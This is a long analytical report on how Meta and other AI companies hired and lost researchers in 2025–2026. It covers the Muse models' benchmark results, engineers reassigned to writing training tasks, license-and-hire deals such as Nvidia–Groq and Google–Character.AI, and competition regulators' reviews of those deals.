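Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving, about eleven months after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models, which it announced on 8 September. Tulloch didn't say where he was going, and Albergotti found no clear reason for the decision.

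Leaving after eleven months was financially odd, because share grants often pay out nothing before the first anniversary and going early could have cost him a lot of money. He may have had faster vesting, which Meta has reportedly offered to other AI researchers, or a large signing bonus. He may also have been rich enough not to care. In any of these cases, money gave him little reason to stay, though it may have helped to recruit him.

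Meta still got some value for the money it spent on Tulloch, who was there for most of the development of the Muse models. Colleagues will keep using whatever he built or taught them, but they can no longer ask him what to do when a training run goes wrong.

Other recent arrivals left even sooner. Meta hired three people from OpenAI's computing team in April 2026, and by July one of them had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group, according to Kan and colleagues. Emily Dalton Smith, who took charge of Meta's internal AI tools in April, left in June (Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026)). In late June Meta recruited a team from the AI safety start-up Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and about three months later it let the team go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn’t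 work out as planned". Meta blamed a clash of working styles, according to the Korean report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026).

These cases do not establish a rate of departure, because news outlets report on people who leave after two months but not on those who stay. There is no reliable public count of how many of the researchers hired in 2025 are still at Meta.

Senior people were also still joining Meta. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, had returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026 and moved to Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). His move suggests that a year of bad publicity had not made Meta unacceptable to leading researchers. But he had worked at three rival labs in less than a year, so his arrival is weak evidence of how long he will stay.

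### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The rebuilt division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. A team led by Wang had built it in nine months, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta presented it as a small, fast model for testing its new methods before training larger ones (Fortune (2026)). Unlike the Llama models, it was not available to download.

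The table follows Meta's models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines the results of several tests into one score.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Reported above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

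The April result comes from The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, the September result from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October result from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). Meta's newest and strongest model is very unlikely to be six points worse than its September model, so the index itself presumably changed. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within a row. In October, for example, Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by three.

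Meta therefore went from a failed model to one near the top of this index in about 18 months. Not all reviewers were impressed by the lab's first model, Muse Spark. Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* described it as catching up with rivals without overtaking them. Kan and colleagues wrote that it trailed two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. Both came out at around the same time, which may be why The Decoder still placed Muse Spark in the top five at its launch.

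Meta compares poorly with the Chinese labs, which had done as well or better without paying enormous sums to hire OpenAI's researchers and, in the view of Kan and colleagues, with too little computing power to reach the frontier. Meta's campaign first returned it to a level that other companies had reached for less money.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. It claimed that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Kan and colleagues tried it before its release and judged it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 for general agentic work. Opus 4.6 was already available when the first Muse Spark came out in April, so by their estimate Meta was at least three months behind Anthropic.

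When Meta released version 1.3 in September, Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)). The variant that came third on the index was available only to some of Meta's partners, so few outsiders could check whether it performed as well in ordinary use. Six days after the release, Meta launched the Muse agent, which can send emails and shop online with a user's permission.

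Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) judged them competitive on paper but criticised their pricing and Meta's weak support for business customers. Three days later Meta returned to open weights with a version of Muse Spark that has 816 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses 42 billion at a time. The title of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), compares it only with other American open models, not Chinese ones.

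### Meta's rate of improvement

SemiAnalysis made the most detailed case for Meta in July, before the two strongest Muse models existed. Kan and colleagues argued that how fast Meta was improving (its "slope") mattered more than where it stood (its "intercept"). They thought that a company that replaces its whole team will do badly for a while, but that Meta had got through that period. They expected Meta to become excellent in data, talent and computing power, and thought no other large cloud company or neolab was likely to do the same. So they thought Meta had the best chance of catching OpenAI and Anthropic.

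Results since then have partly supported them. Even on their optimistic assumptions, they didn't expect Meta to catch up before the end of 2026, but by October one of Meta's models had beaten an OpenAI flagship model on a prominent index.

Fast improvement from a low starting point is weak evidence that Meta will take the lead. A lab that is behind can hire people who have already seen which methods work elsewhere. Once it has caught up, that knowledge is no longer enough, and the lab has to discover something new. Suppose a company goes from 40 points to 55 in a year while the leader goes from 55 to 60. At those rates the company would take the lead in about six months, but only if further points were as easy to gain as the first 15.

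Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it on similar tasks. SemiAnalysis engineers who tried version 1.1 found that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing their cause, and the firm moved none of its own work to it. Meta reports in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. The comparison includes only Meta's own models and tasks that Meta chose, so it can't show how well Muse Wonder generalises compared with Claude or GPT.

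Kan and colleagues also named three signs that would make them much less confident: a long-term deal to sell computing power without a way to reclaim it, the closure of the group making training tasks, and the loss of top researchers. They wrote that any one of these could amount to a "death sentence" for the lab. Tulloch left two months later. Muse Wonder still came out, so losing one famous researcher was not fatal in the short run, though he had been there for most of the work on it.

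SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest here too, because it sells the model behind its computing forecasts. One of the article's authors discloses that he shares a home with an Anthropic researcher. Any resulting bias presumably wouldn't favour Meta.

### Engineers reassigned to making training tasks

In late May 2026, during a round of layoffs and restructuring, Meta moved about 3,000 engineers into a new organisation that makes tasks for training its models. They included 70% of Meta's new graduates and a significant number of senior staff, according to Kan and colleagues.

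These tasks are for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a piece of work and training strengthens whatever led to success. An engineer might take a real bug, give the model a copy of the code and the tools to fix it, and write tests that check the fix. The model learns nothing if the task is too easy or so hard that it never succeeds. The engineer also has to stop the model from passing the tests without fixing the bug.

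Kan and colleagues think this work is difficult and valuable. They compare Meta's effort with Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI labs and recorded about 2.5 million hours of their work in the second quarter of 2026. About 4,800 people working full time would produce that many hours, so Meta's 3,000 would provide a little over 60% as many.

It is less clear that the tasks are worth what they cost to make. Another supplier, Mechanize, pays its engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. At that rate a task costs about $7,700 in pay, while labs buy decent coding tasks for $5,000 or more. If Meta's engineers are paid about as much and work at about the same rate, having them make tasks is worthwhile only if their tasks are better than the cheaper ones on the market, or if the engineers had little else of value to do. Kan and colleagues expect Meta's tasks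 to be better than Mercor's average.

Many of the engineers hated the change. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes an open revolt in the 6,500-person unit, where skilled engineers objected to being drafted into labelling data. Even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". The unit is more than twice the size of the group SemiAnalysis described, perhaps because not everyone in it makes tasks. Meta had also begun recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to collect examples of office work. After complaints, it strengthened privacy protections and let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes.

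The reassigned engineers had joined Meta to build products and had not chosen to make tasks, so their complaint depends little on whether task-making deserves its bad reputation. Kim blamed a similar lack of choice for the early departures of acquired staff, although the reassigned engineers had at least chosen to join Meta. Engineers with good offers elsewhere can leave most easily, so Meta may lose the people who would have made the best tasks.

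The damage to organic recruitment could be greater than the damage to current staff. Students who accept offers from Meta now have good reason to fear that they won't write software for its products. Most 2026 graduates had probably accepted their jobs before the change, so the class of 2027 is the first likely to show an effect, and Meta has not published its acceptance rates for that class. Facebook's disputed figures from 2019 suggest that acceptances can fall sharply while a company keeps growing.

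Meta could offer graduates more money to make up for it. If 1,000 of them each wanted an extra $20,000 a year, this would cost $20 million a year, little more than 1% of the reported maximum value of its first offer to Tulloch. But the students who most want to build products may go elsewhere whatever graduate salary Meta is likely to offer. A company that fills its junior jobs with people who came for the money will later have to promote senior engineers from that group or go back to hiring them from rivals.

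So far the market for senior researchers has been different. Metz joined two months after the revolt became public. Researchers at his level can negotiate what they will work on, which new graduates usually can't.

### Pay, computing power and data

Meta changed its staff, chip supply and training data at about the same time, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate, though the order of events gives some clues.

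Meta had enough money for chips when Llama 4 failed. Gizmodo put its planned capital spending for 2025 at $66–72 billion, so the whole Scale deal cost about a fifth of one year's investment. If chips alone had been enough, the old team should have done better. This suggests that the main obstacle was people or organisation, though not necessarily a shortage of star researchers. Besides hiring, Meta changed who made decisions and rebuilt its training methods from scratch. Some of its existing researchers might have produced a better model under those conditions at their normal pay.

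Muse Spark is the best evidence of what the new team knew. By Meta's own figures, reported by VentureBeat, it needed less than a tenth of the computing power of Llama 4 Maverick to reach comparable capabilities, a saving that more chips can't explain. But the whole industry found more efficient methods in the year between the two models, and other labs published many of them, so some of the saving would have been available to any competent team that started again in 2025. Recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind probably helped Meta find it sooner, since they had seen some of the alternatives fail.

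Computing power seems to have mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its giant data centre in Ohio, and attributes the model's better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which are models before they are trained for particular kinds of work. A start-up with equally good researchers could not have copied that step without a similar supply of chips. Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more computing power for AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta needs some of it to choose posts and advertisements, but when Kan and colleagues counted only the sites they assigned to the new division, their estimate still gave Meta about as much computing power for training as either lab.

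The contribution of the new training tasks is the hardest to judge. Engineers began making them full time less than five months before Muse Wonder came out, and Meta trained both Wonder models on long, varied coding tasks. Meta has not reported how many of those tasks came from its own staff rather than suppliers, or how the models would have performed without them.

Spending on pay and spending on chips also make each other more effective. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments, so Meta's data centres probably made its offers more attractive. Meta hired some people to help obtain more chips, including the three from OpenAI's computing team and Dina Powell McCormick, a former adviser to two American presidents, who was hired as president and vice-chair in January 2026. Adding up separate shares of the improvement for pay and chips would therefore count some of it twice.

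Departures may eventually provide a better test, because some of the researchers hired in 2025 will leave as their shares vest, while Meta will keep its data centres. If Meta's models keep up with its rivals' after many of those researchers have gone, either they passed on much of what they knew or their knowledge mattered less than the chips. If the models fall behind while Meta's computing power keeps growing, the recruits took needed knowledge with them, and Meta will have to pay for it again.

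## Case reports: deals that license technology and hire the team

Meta hired most of its new researchers one at a time. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also gained groups of people at once, by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its leaders. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, notes that these deals are sometimes called reverse acqui-hires, because the buyer takes the people and leaves the company behind. The largest has cost Nvidia $17 billion. Another brought Noam Shazeer back to Google, but he left again less than two years later.

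### Who gets the money

The buyer pays the start-up a fee to license its code, models or chip designs. It also hires the people it wants, usually with share grants that vest over several years. The start-up can then pass most of the fee on to its shareholders.

Suppose investors have put $400 million into a start-up and own half of it, while the founders own 30% and other employees 20%. A buyer pays a licence fee of $600 million. The start-up keeps $100 million to stay in business and distributes the other $500 million. If the investors have a right to get their money back first, they take $400 million, leaving $60 million for the founders and $40 million for the other employees.

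Selling the whole company for $500 million would divide the money in the same way. After a license-and-hire deal, though, the founders get new jobs and new shares from the buyer, while an employee whom the buyer doesn't want still works for a start-up that has lost its leaders and most of its cash. Her unvested shares may never be worth much.

This happened to many employees of the coding start-up Windsurf when Google hired its leaders in July 2025. Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest of Windsurf within days and promised all remaining staff a share of the proceeds. Few teams left behind can count on finding a buyer so quickly.

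A licence-and-hire deal is faster than a merger partly because the buyer doesn't take on the start-up's debts, customers and lawsuits, so it has less to check. Companies planning a large merger must also notify the American competition authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, but sometimes for many months if officials ask for more documents. An exclusive licence can count as buying an asset under these rules, because it stops everyone else from using the technology. A non-exclusive licence or a job offer normally doesn't. The buyer therefore benefits from making the licence non-exclusive, even if nobody else is likely to want one.

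Speed matters more when the buyer mainly wants a company's employees, because they can accept other offers while lawyers work on a merger. MSNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion* reports that an investor in the AI chip start-up Groq said the company's deal with Nvidia came together quickly.

### Noam Shazeer leaves Google twice

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 as about its 200th employee, according to *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. Moyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* that he worked on spelling correction for Google's search engine before turning to AI. In 2017 he and seven co-authors introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He also helped develop mixture-of-experts models, which save computing power by using only part of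 the model for each piece of text.

By 2021 Shazeer and his colleague Daniel De Freitas had helped build a chatbot called LaMDA, but Google was slow to turn it into a product. Kahn writes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026) that Shazeer is thought to have argued in an anonymous memo, later leaked, that Google was too bureaucratic and cautious to beat nimbler rivals. The two men left and founded Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. The memo looked prescient when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

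In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion and rehired both of the company's founders. Several other researchers returned with them, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, became a vice-president and one of the leaders of Gemini. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture. Sam Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began.

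Shazeer hasn't said publicly why he left. Kahn doubts it was for money, since Shazeer reportedly earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal and probably had Google share options that vested unusually fast. But OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its shares could have made him much richer.

Chinese commentators blamed Google's management for Shazeer's second departure. Huxiu writes that new chat products still needed months of review by several departments after he returned, and that Google removed one of his controversial internal posts and restricted his posting. TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* argues that Google, whose parent earns nearly 80% of its revenue from advertising, wanted Gemini mainly to protect that business. Neither account relies on anything Shazeer has said about leaving again. But current and former DeepMind employees told Kahn that the lab was bureaucratic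 and highly averse to risk. Google may have paid Shazeer to come back without fixing the problems that made him leave the first time.

### What Google got for $2.7 billion

Shazeer stayed at Google for about 22 months. If Google had paid the whole $2.7 billion for him, he would have cost about $120 million a month. But Google also got a licence, De Freitas and the other researchers, some of whom may still work there. If Shazeer made hundreds of millions, at least $1.7 billion went to other people or stayed in Character.AI.

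Gemini improved while he was there, and Huxiu credits him with helping it match ChatGPT on several tests. Kan and colleagues say Google had "a brief moment in the spotlight" with Gemini 3 Pro and its image generator, Nano Banana, but then faded. According to Kahn, by June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax. Many other people worked on Gemini, using Google's chips and data, so neither its rise nor its decline can be attributed to one of its leaders.

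Even a small contribution from Shazeer could have justified the price. Suppose Google spent $60 billion over two years on computing power for Gemini, and his ideas let it do the same work with 5% less. That would save $3 billion. This is plausible because he specialises in efficient model design, which reduces the cost of every training run and every answer. Google also keeps using whatever he built. However, no public estimate of the saving exists, and some of it might have come from people Google already employed.

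Alphabet's share price is weak evidence of whether keeping Shazeer was worth $2.7 billion. It fell by more than 5% on the Monday after he and John Jumper announced their departures. That drop, roughly $200 billion for a company worth $4 trillion, far exceeds $2.7 billion, but investors were reacting to two departures at once, and Fortune reported at the time that markets were falling sharply worldwide.

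Google also kept Shazeer away from its competitors for 22 months. Altman's comment suggests that OpenAI would gladly have hired him in 2024. Economists' models of talent hoarding show why this delay might be worth paying for even if the person hired achieves little. But Shazeer spent nearly two years helping to lead Gemini, so when he joined OpenAI in 2026 he knew far more about Google's methods than he would have in 2024.

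### Five deals compared

The table lists the deals in order. A dash means the cited coverage does not show where the leaders were working in late 2026.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Price | Who moved | Leaders in late 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost the whole team | – (Mustafa Suleyman still at Microsoft in January 2026) | Microsoft's MAI models, from August 2025 |
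| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, other founders and part of the team | – | Nova Act, an agent that uses a web browser, March 2025 |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Shazeer, De Freitas and several researchers | Shazeer at OpenAI; De Freitas – | Later Gemini models |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Both founders and some research staff | – | Antigravity, a coding tool, November 2025 |
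| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | Most of the team | – | Groq 3 chip, March 2026 |

The price of Nvidia's deal comes from its accounts, and the other four prices come from press reports. The figure for Inflection is in Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators writing to the competition authorities, describe who left Windsurf. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building* (2025) reports that Nvidia hired most of Groq's team. None of these sources gives an exact number of people hired, so the deals can't be compared by cost per person.

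Microsoft's deal with Inflection brought it a team that had built a chatbot, Pi, but hadn't found many users. Pi was broadly as capable as many competitors' chatbots and was designed to be more emotionally intelligent. Microsoft put Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, in charge of its consumer AI products. It has kept him but has not become a leader in AI. Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the company had lost its early lead in coding tools and failed to make good use of its access to OpenAI's technology.

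Adept had been building software that operates a computer by clicking and typing, and Amazon's Nova Act does much the same in a web browser. Nova Act came out nine months after the deal, so the team apparently continued its earlier work. The deal didn't solve Amazon's wider recruitment problem. A few months after Amazon hired Luan, its recruiters were still complaining that candidates saw the company as behind in generative AI.

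Google's Windsurf deal is harder to judge. OpenAI had planned to buy the start-up for about $3 billion, so Google gained experienced developers and kept them from a competitor. Four months later, Google released its own coding tool, Antigravity. Yet a year after the deal, Kan and colleagues thought Google was "far from a compelling agentic coding product" (an agentic product can carry out long programming tasks by itself). Anthropic and OpenAI were improving their coding tools in the same period, so Google could have made progress without catching up.

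### What Nvidia's accounts say about Groq

Groq's chips are for inference, or running trained models. On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire people including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. The deal is especially informative because Nvidia had to put a value on what it got.

According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company paid $13 billion when its deal with Groq closed and owed another $4 billion within a year. It bought no Groq shares, existing products or customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it, and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill.

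Goodwill is the part of a purchase price left after subtracting the value of everything the buyer can list separately. A company can't list employees as property, so the value of a hired team goes into goodwill. Nvidia attributes the Groq goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. About 85% of the recorded value therefore depends on what people will do next, and 15% on technology that already existed. The accounts don't give separate values for the workforce and the future technology, but the two are closely linked because the same engineers have to develop that technology.

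News reports had put the price at $20 billion. The $3 billion difference may be pay that employees get only if they stay, which accounting rules normally treat as wages, but Nvidia has not explained it. Even $17 billion was nearly two and a half times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. Nvidia (2026) reported a net profit of $118 billion for the six months to July 2026, so $17 billion was less than a month's profit. By then, Nvidia had paid Groq $2.9 billion of the outstanding $4 billion.

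Nvidia's accounts probably won't show whether Groq's team was worth what Nvidia paid. Nvidia must write down goodwill only if the division it is assigned to becomes worth less than its value in the accounts. Nvidia assigned Groq's goodwill to the division that sells almost all its AI chips, and that division's worth would not fall below its value in the accounts even if every engineer from Groq resigned.

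Nvidia announced its first chip based on Groq's technology in March 2026, less than three months after the deal, and said by August that systems using the chip were in full production. That is too little time to design a chip, and Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) assumes that most of the development happened before the deal. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) adds that Groq was already preparing its next chip for manufacture and had missed its own deadlines. Nvidia helped to bring a nearly finished product to market, so the first real test of the team at Nvidia will be a chip that it designs there from the start.

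### The British ruling on Inflection

Regulators must first decide whether hiring a team can count as a merger. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, decided in 2024 that it could. British law covers cases in which two "enterprises" stop being separate, and an enterprise is a set of business activities, not necessarily a company.

Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that this let the team continue its plans for consumer products inside Microsoft, so Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business even though Inflection still existed. The CMA added that hiring a team with relevant know-how might count as such an acquisition even without a licence, because AI technology goes out of date quickly unless the people who understand it keep working on it.

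The deal also had to increase Microsoft's share of some market to at least a quarter. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites, and it counted visits to ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. Pi added no more than five percentage points to Microsoft's share.

The CMA found that it could block the deal but allowed it, because Pi had few British users and had struggled to keep them, and because competitors could easily copy its features if customers came to want them. The CMA might not allow a similar deal for a more successful start-up. In Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA’s Decision* (2024), the lawyer Ronan Scanlan warned that many companies might now have to work out whether hiring people was a merger.

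The CMA asked for comments in April 2024 and announced its decision on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The staff had left Inflection more than five months earlier. Even if the CMA had objected, it could hardly have ordered engineers to return to their old jobs.

### American investigations

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for mergers with the Justice Department, was asking about Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept in mid-2024, according to press reports. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether such deals were an attempt to get around merger review. He also blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for driving companies to make these deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC to reportedly closely review Big Tech talent deals from startups*.

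WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) separates two concerns. The first is that a company may be avoiding its duty to notify the authorities. The second is that it may be removing a young competitor, which could be illegal even if no notice was required.

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since soon after the Groq deal and has sent a formal request for information, the New York Times reported in September 2026. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) summarises the report, which says the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal. The penalty for failing to notify regulators is a little over $50,000 a day. From the announcement of the deal to the date of the report, that would come to about $14 million, which is less than 0.1% of what Nvidia paid and probably too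 little to deter a company of its size.

Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) set out the case against Nvidia in a March 2026 letter to its chief executive. They cite a federal rule that lets officials disregard the form of a deal made to avoid notification and look at its substance, and they argue that in substance Nvidia acquired Groq. Other companies may still license Groq's designs, but the designs are worth much less to them now that the people who would have improved them work for Nvidia. The senators also cite a report that OpenAI had been talking to Groq about using its chips, and that the talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia.

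Nvidia told Reuters that the story of Groq was "a prime example of the American system working as designed", rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and that its cloud service would continue without interruption. Companies that make such deals can also argue that engineers are free to change jobs, that a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology open to everyone, and that start-ups are easier to fund if investors can expect a deal like this when a product struggles.

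The last argument is stronger for Inflection than for Groq. Groq had missed deadlines, and More Than Moore doubted that its chips were practical for large installations without a particular customer in mind. But Groq had raised $750 million three months before the deal and may have been close to winning OpenAI as a customer. By the senators' figures, Nvidia sold about 90% of high-end data-centre graphics chips, so the loss of even a small competitor mattered more in that market than in chatbots.

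It may be harder to prove that Nvidia chose a licence to avoid review. Nvidia could say that it didn't want Groq's cloud service, which competes with some of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's accounts weaken the claim that it was mainly paying for a licence, but accounting rules and competition law define the purchase of a business differently.

### Why one leader left and another stayed

Shazeer left Google 22 months after his deal, while Suleyman was still Microsoft's top AI executive 22 months after his. Google had paid about four times as much, so price doesn't explain the difference. Suleyman joined Microsoft to run a large part of its AI work, with nearly all his colleagues and the freedom to continue their plans. Shazeer returned as one of several leaders of an existing project, at a company he had left because it moved too slowly. Authority over their own work may therefore do more to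 keep such people than the amount their investors receive.

But the two men also had different alternatives. Labs compete fiercely for model designers like Shazeer, and OpenAI could offer him shares before its listing. Suleyman's job is mainly to run an organisation, and few other companies could offer him one as large. Shazeer may also have left when he did because leaving no longer cost him much. Kahn presumes that any period he had to stay to collect his full payment had ended.

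We can also infer little about the rest of a team from where its founder works now. Google could have kept most of the researchers who came with Shazeer, and Microsoft could have lost many of Suleyman's engineers, whether or not the founders themselves stayed. Counting how many of the 2024 recruits are still in their jobs would provide much better evidence.

Only the three deals from 2024 are old enough to measure two-year retention. Kim's study of high-tech companies found that 35% of people hired directly left within two years. If the main leader in each of the three deals had the same chance of leaving, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one left in that time, so the difference between Shazeer and Suleyman could easily be chance.

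## Case reports: well-funded start-ups that lost founders, and start-ups founded by leavers

Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its six co-founders within a year, and xAI lost all eleven researchers who founded it with Elon Musk. The founders of a new lab choose their own projects and own a large part of the company, so if authority and shares were enough to keep senior researchers, founders should be among the last to leave.

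### The founding team at Thinking Machines

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a group that came largely from OpenAI. That July the company raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors. Kahn and Goldman call the round Silicon Valley's largest ever and put the company's value at about $12 billion. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) values the company at $8 billion before the investment, which would make it worth about $10 billion afterwards.

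Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that autumn. In January 2026 OpenAI hired back two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Within a day there were reports that two other researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave, in July.

By then 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). That is 31% in about 17 months. SignalFire found that 67% of OpenAI's recruits stayed for two years, and at that rate the group would have lost about ten people. Three extra departures are too few to show that the founding team as a whole was leaving unusually fast, though people with founders' shares might be expected to stay longer than ordinary recruits. It is more notable that Thinking Machines lost two-thirds of its co-founders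 but only about a quarter of the other founding members.

### Two accounts of Zoph's departure

On 14 January Murati announced that Thinking Machines Lab had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer. She gave his job to Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch at Meta. Fidji Simo, head of applications at OpenAI, announced OpenAI's new hires 58 minutes later, according to Briefly's *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders*, a repost of a TechCrunch story.

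The technology publication Core Memory reported that Murati had told staff she dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Neither company nor Zoph responded to Kahn and Goldman on the record.

The two accounts differ on why Zoph left that day. But Simo said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so by OpenAI's own account it was recruiting him before he lost his job.

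Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph at OpenAI, so a small part of the team moved together. All three had worked at OpenAI before and already knew many of its people and some of its software, which made them easier to hire back. A start-up that recruits mostly from one lab is therefore especially vulnerable to losing staff to that lab.

### What $2 billion could buy

Thinking Machines could probably have afforded many cash packages of around $1 million a year, although Kahn and Goldman think new labs struggle to keep people partly because they cannot. Paying 50 people $1 million each would have cost $50 million a year, or 2.5% of its seed round. But it could not match offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for one person, and it needed much of its money for chips.

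A start-up has to rely mostly on shares to keep its founders, and this works less well when the founders doubt the valuation. Suppose a founder owns 4% of a lab worth $12 billion. Her stake is worth $480 million on paper and vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she keeps $120 million and gives up $360 million. But if she thinks the shares have only a one-in-four chance of holding their value and will otherwise be worth nothing, the unvested part is worth $90 million to her. A rival can then outbid the lab by offering her $100 million in shares that she expects to sell soon.

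A higher valuation would give her more reason to stay at the lab, but each departure makes staying less attractive because it gives the remaining founders reason to think the lab is less likely to succeed.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with employees at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money, and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. The researcher also mentioned frustration about Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, but thought it had largely passed. This account is second-hand and comes from one person. Safe Superintelligence also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

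Axios suggested that venture capitalists should demand tighter terms to retain founders. Slower vesting, for example, would raise the cost of leaving. But it would also make the investor less attractive to founders with several funding offers, who are the founders rivals most want to hire.

### Weng's return to OpenAI

Weng's departure is harder to explain by pay. She wrote in a farewell letter that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her past what her health could sustain, and that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Her last day was 28 July. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining the company to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build better ones.

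Some coverage treated this as a contradiction, but 虎嗅网 points out that Weng wanted to give up being a co-founder, not research. She wrote in her letter that she hoped her next job would not be as a co-founder. A co-founder is responsible for the whole company, while a research leader at a large lab can leave fundraising, hiring and customers mostly to others. The seven months began around the time Zoph and Metz left, which may have created more work for the remaining founders, though Weng did not blame the departures.

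Her case shows that being a founder has drawbacks as well as benefits. A larger seed round doesn't reduce a founder's responsibility and may increase it, since investors expect more from a company worth $12 billion. Because of that responsibility, a competitor can sometimes hire a founder by offering a narrower job.

### Thinking Machines after the departures

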